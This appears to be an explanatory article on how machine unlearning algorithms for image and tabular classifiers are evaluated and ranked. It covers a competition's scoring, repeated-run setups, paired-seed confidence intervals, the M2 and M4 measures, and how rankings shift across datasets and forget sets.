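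Fine-tuning did much worse in the competition, where it had the lowest forgetting score, F. It ran for one pass through the data at a fixed learning rate, and Triantafillou and colleagues don't list it among the methods they tuned. Better settings might have helped, and part of the difference may also come from the measures, since F and the accuracy gap often give different results.

Triantafillou and colleagues tuned five other older methods. For each, they tried up to 27 combinations of settings, calculated the competition's final score ten times per combination, and kept the combination with the best average. Several competition entries still scored higher, which makes poor settings a less likely explanation for their lead. However, the entrants could design their methods for the score, while the organisers could only adjust the older methods' settings.

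### What the repetitions leave out

Two algorithms can get different scores by chance, even under equal conditions. The size of this effect depends on which steps researchers repeat. Triantafillou and colleagues compared three ways of repeating their evaluation, each of which needs a set of unlearned models and a set of retrained models.

In the *Full* setup, researchers train new original models, apply unlearning to each, and train new retrained models for every repetition. In *Reuse-N-N*, they train N original and N retrained models once and repeat only the unlearning. *Reuse-N-1* also reuses the N retrained models, but every unlearned model starts from the same original model. The competition used *Reuse-N-1* with N = 512 and no repetitions because the other setups required too much computation.

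They also tried *bootstrapping*, training a fixed pool of models and drawing each set from it at random, with replacement. The table shows how many models each approach has to train for 20 repetitions with N = 1,024.

| | Original models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Bootstrapping from a pool of 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Reuse-N-N | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Reuse-N-1 | 1 | 1,024 |

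The F scores were similar under the first three approaches, and the order of the algorithms was stable. Reuse-N-N therefore needed only a twentieth of the training to give much the same ranking as the Full setup. However, its confidence intervals show only the variation that comes from unlearning, because every repetition uses the same original and retrained models.

Reuse-N-1 gave Fanchuan too low a score. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that this is because Fanchuan is the most deterministic of the entries and adds no random noise. Suppose, for example, that original models have an average logit of 4 on a withdrawn picture and retrained models have an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An algorithm that always lowers the logit by exactly 2 matches retraining perfectly if it starts from many different original models. But if it always starts from one model with a logit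 of 4.5, every unlearned model has a logit of 2.5. The retrained models are spread out around 2, so an attacker can easily recognise the spike at 2.5. An algorithm that adds noise would produce a wider spread even from a single starting model.

Fanchuan won the competition despite this disadvantage. The setup that needs the least compute therefore still has some use, but it favours algorithms that add noise, and its result depends on which original model the organisers trained.

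### Comparing two algorithms over paired seeds

Pairing the runs makes better use of a small number of models. For each seed, researchers train one original model and apply both algorithms to it. Unlearning is harder on some original models than on others, but this affects both algorithms, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the effect.

In this invented example, two algorithms, P and Q, unlearn the same six original models. A higher score is better.

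| Seed | P | Q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.014. Dividing by the square root of 6 gives a standard error of 0.0058. For six pairs, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.57 standard errors on either side of the average:

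0.03 ± 2.57 × 0.0058, or about 0.015 to 0.045.

The interval doesn't include zero, so the data support the claim that P scores higher. If the researchers had treated the results as two separate groups of six instead of pairing them, the interval would have been about −0.08 to 0.14, too wide to tell which algorithm scores higher. Scores vary by about 0.2 from one original model to another, and without pairing, this variation hides the small but consistent difference between P and Q.

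The interval applies only to new seeds on the same task, not to other data or another forget set. With a score such as F, which needs hundreds of models, each row of the table would require repeating the whole evaluation.

Ranking eight algorithms means comparing 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce 1.4 false differences on average, so researchers have to correct for the number of comparisons. When a ranking reports one score per algorithm without an interval, as with SimNPO's narrow lead over RMU, readers can't tell whether a small gap would remain with a different random seed.

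### Four algorithms that the tests couldn't separate

Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, compared gradient ascent, NegGrad+, fine-tuning and SCRUB with this kind of correction. They trained small networks on ten tabular datasets, such as income and medical records, and removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the records at random. With ten seeds per dataset, this gave 100 results per algorithm for each forget-set size.

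Their two main measures use the network's second-to-last layer, which represents each record as a list of numbers. The first, M2, compares the unlearned model's lists with those of a retrained model. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Then

M2 = average similarity for forgotten records − median similarity for retained records.

A value of zero means the unlearned model matches the retrained one as closely on forgotten records as on retained ones. A negative value suggests incomplete removal.

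M4 doesn't need a retrained model. For each forgotten record, it finds the most similar retained record inside the unlearned model. It then calculates the share of retained records whose own nearest neighbour is no closer than that. A forgotten record that blends in should score about 0.50. A higher score suggests that the model still contains information about the record, and a lower score suggests that unlearning moved it too far from the retained records.

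Cosma and Finke compared all six pairs of algorithms on four measures, for a total of 24 tests. After correction, no pair differed significantly on M2, M4 or the accuracy of a membership inference attack. The tests could detect fairly small differences, since fine-tuning and SCRUB both kept significantly higher accuracy on retained data than the other two algorithms, by only about 1 percentage point at a forget fraction of 5%.

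They conclude that the leftover traces are a property of the unlearning task, not of any one algorithm. The tests don't fully support this, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. A fifth method, Bad Teacher, trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set. In separate tests, it did differ from the other four on M4 when 1% of the records were removed, but by at most about 0.01.

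The main tests also ran all four algorithms at one fixed learning rate, without tuning it for each dataset. On Phoneme, a dataset of speech sounds, Cosma and Finke report M2 at three learning rates. At the lowest, which changed the model least, all four algorithms scored −0.0003. At the middle rate, the one used in the main tests, NegGrad+ was furthest from zero at −0.0074, compared with −0.0020 for gradient ascent. At the highest, the order of these two reversed, with gradient ascent furthest from zero at −0.0618 and NegGrad+ at −0.0216.

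The details of the measure had a similar effect. The table gives M2 for a forget fraction of 5%, first as defined above, then with the mean similarity for retained records instead of the median, and finally for models trained on small batches rather than the whole dataset at once.

| | Main version | With the mean | Small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −0.00097 | +0.00053 | +0.00575 |
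| NegGrad+ | −0.00203 | +0.00033 | −0.00195 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.00134 | −0.00003 | +0.00536 |
| SCRUB | −0.00122 | +0.00007 | +0.00640 |

Ranked by distance from zero, gradient ascent comes first in the main version and last with the mean. NegGrad+ comes last in the main version and first with small batches. A ranking based on just one column would therefore reflect the choice of formula or training method.

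M2 works only if the original and retrained models share a seed, because two networks can represent the same information in vectors that point in quite different directions. It also needs full-batch training, as Cosma and Finke acknowledge, because random batches make even models with the same seed drift apart. Cosma and Finke also used one unlearning seed for each training seed, so their results don't show how much the four algorithms vary from run to run on the same model.

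### From faces to handwriting

A well-measured difference on one task may still disappear on another. Triantafillou and colleagues tested this by running the competition algorithms on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes. They made the new task as similar as possible to the old one by cutting the data to the same size, using the same type of network and removing all the pictures by certain writers, 467 in total, just as the competition had removed all the pictures of certain people.

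They first ran the algorithms with the settings from the face task. They then tuned them lightly, trying three values for each of three settings. Sebastian remained one of the strongest methods. With the old settings it was by far the best, perhaps because it is so simple. Other entries did less well:

- Fanchuan, the competition's winner, had no good settings among those the organisers tried.
- Seif adjusted its training for the ten age groups in the face data. This part couldn't work with 62 classes, so the organisers replaced it with ordinary training.
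- Some of the top entries scored below the older random-label method, which did notably well after light tuning.

This shows which algorithms are easy to reuse, but not which would be best after thorough tuning. Triantafillou and colleagues say that more tuning might change the order again. Ease of reuse matters more to a company with little time for tuning than to one that plans to run one algorithm for years and has time to look for better settings.

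### Nine more tasks

Cadet and colleagues ran a broader test with much more tuning. They tested both ResNet-18 and TinyViT, a small vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on four image datasets. They tested only ResNet-18 on a fifth dataset, which uses faces to predict age, making nine tasks in total.

Their first measure, retention deviation, adds up the relative differences in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the retain, forget and test sets. Zero is best. The second, indiscernibility, is

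1 − |2 × attack accuracy − 1|,

which is 1 when a simple membership inference attack does no better than chance. On each task, they used a clustering method to sort the algorithms into three groups, so that tiny differences wouldn't count as differences in rank. The table shows how often some of the algorithms reached the top group. The last column counts the tasks on which no other algorithm dominated them on the two measures together.

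| | Competition place | Top group, retention deviation | Top group, indiscernibility | Not dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Kookmin | 2 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Seif | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Sebastian | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Convolution Transpose | 5 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Amnesiacs | 6 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Sun | 7 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | – | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| SalUn | – | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| NegGrad+ | – | 5 | 5 | 0 |
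| SCRUB | – | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gradient ascent | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The competition's ranking did not predict these results well. Fanchuan reached the top group less often than several entries that had finished behind it, and Cadet and colleagues call Fanchuan less reliable across datasets and networks. Convolution Transpose was one of the most reliable, although Triantafillou and colleagues had left it out of their analysis because they couldn't reproduce it. It swaps the rows and columns of the weights in certain layers, then trains on the retain set. The measures differ from the competition's, so part of the change in ranking may come from the measures rather than the new data.

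Fanchuan's results also show that transfer depends on tuning. The competition organisers searched a small grid of settings for it on FEMNIST and found no good ones. After 300 trials on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, it had the lowest retention deviation of all the algorithms, at 0.04.

Kookmin was consistently good and shares first place on both measures, but it was dominated on every task, so it never offered the best combination of the two. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, it classified only 38% of test pictures correctly, compared with 55% for the retrained model. A company with that task would do better to choose by results on its own kind of data than by the overall ranking.

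The groups also mean different things on different tasks. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the *bottom* group of algorithms for ResNet-18 had an average retention deviation of 0.08, while the *top* group on CIFAR-100 averaged 0.09. The clustering always makes three groups, even if all the algorithms do well, so being in the bottom group on an easy task may not matter.

### Other forget sets and later requests

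All nine tasks removed a random 10% of the training pictures in a single request. Cadet and colleagues warn that their results may not apply when the amount removed is different, when whole classes are removed, or when requests are repeated. In the UnleScore benchmark, gradient ascent's rank depended heavily on the dataset, and its early lead shrank after a second request. A company that receives removal requests every month therefore needs to test a series of removals.

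The type of forget set matters because models memorise some data much more than the rest. Cosma and Finke also calculated M4 before unlearning, to see whether there was anything to remove. For random pictures from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house numbers, it was close to 0.50, so the original model already treated the forget set much like other data. On such a task, an algorithm that does nothing gets an almost perfect M4. With ResNet-18, NegGrad+ lowered M4 to between 0.03 and 0.16, and SCRUB to between 0.11 and 0.37, which made both look worse than doing nothing.

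The four algorithms that looked alike on tables of records behaved quite differently when used to remove all the pictures of certain people from a face dataset. The original model had an M4 of 0.94 when those people made up 1% of the data. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning left most of the traces in place, with M4 values between 0.70 and 0.91 across the three forget fractions. SCRUB overshot to 0.24 at the smallest fraction. These experiments used only five seeds, and the same caution about tuning applies.

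For small forget sets, the choice of records can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Cosma and Finke repeated their main experiment with different random forget sets. When the sets contained 12 records or fewer, the standard deviation of M2 between sets was as high as 0.0048, more than four times the largest difference between the four algorithms' averages at a forget fraction of 5%. With 1,000 records or more, the standard deviation was at most 0.0007. Most individual withdrawals involve small sets, so researchers need to test many small sets before they can rank algorithms for handling such withdrawals.

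Some pictures also seem hard to forget even when the model never trained on them. Cadet and colleagues trained ten models on CIFAR-100 without the forget set and attacked each one. About 10% of the pictures in the forget set were classified as forgotten data on every one of the ten models. Random guessing would do this for only about 0.1% of them. The attack was probably reacting to how the pictures looked. A forget set with many such pictures would make every algorithm seem worse.

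Other pictures are hard for some algorithms and easy for others. In the competition data, Triantafillou and colleagues found groups of pictures on which SalUn and the random-label method each left strong traces but Sebastian did not. They point to research on finding the hardest possible forget sets and on what makes a set hard, but they hadn't yet applied it to the competition entries.

If algorithms have different weaknesses, a change in the mix of pictures can reverse their ranking. Suppose one algorithm scores 0.9 on typical faces and 0.3 on unusual ones, while another scores 0.5 and 0.6. On a forget set with equal numbers of each, the first algorithm leads by 0.60 to 0.55. If 70% of the faces are unusual and the scores for each type stay the same, the second algorithm leads by 0.57 to 0.48.
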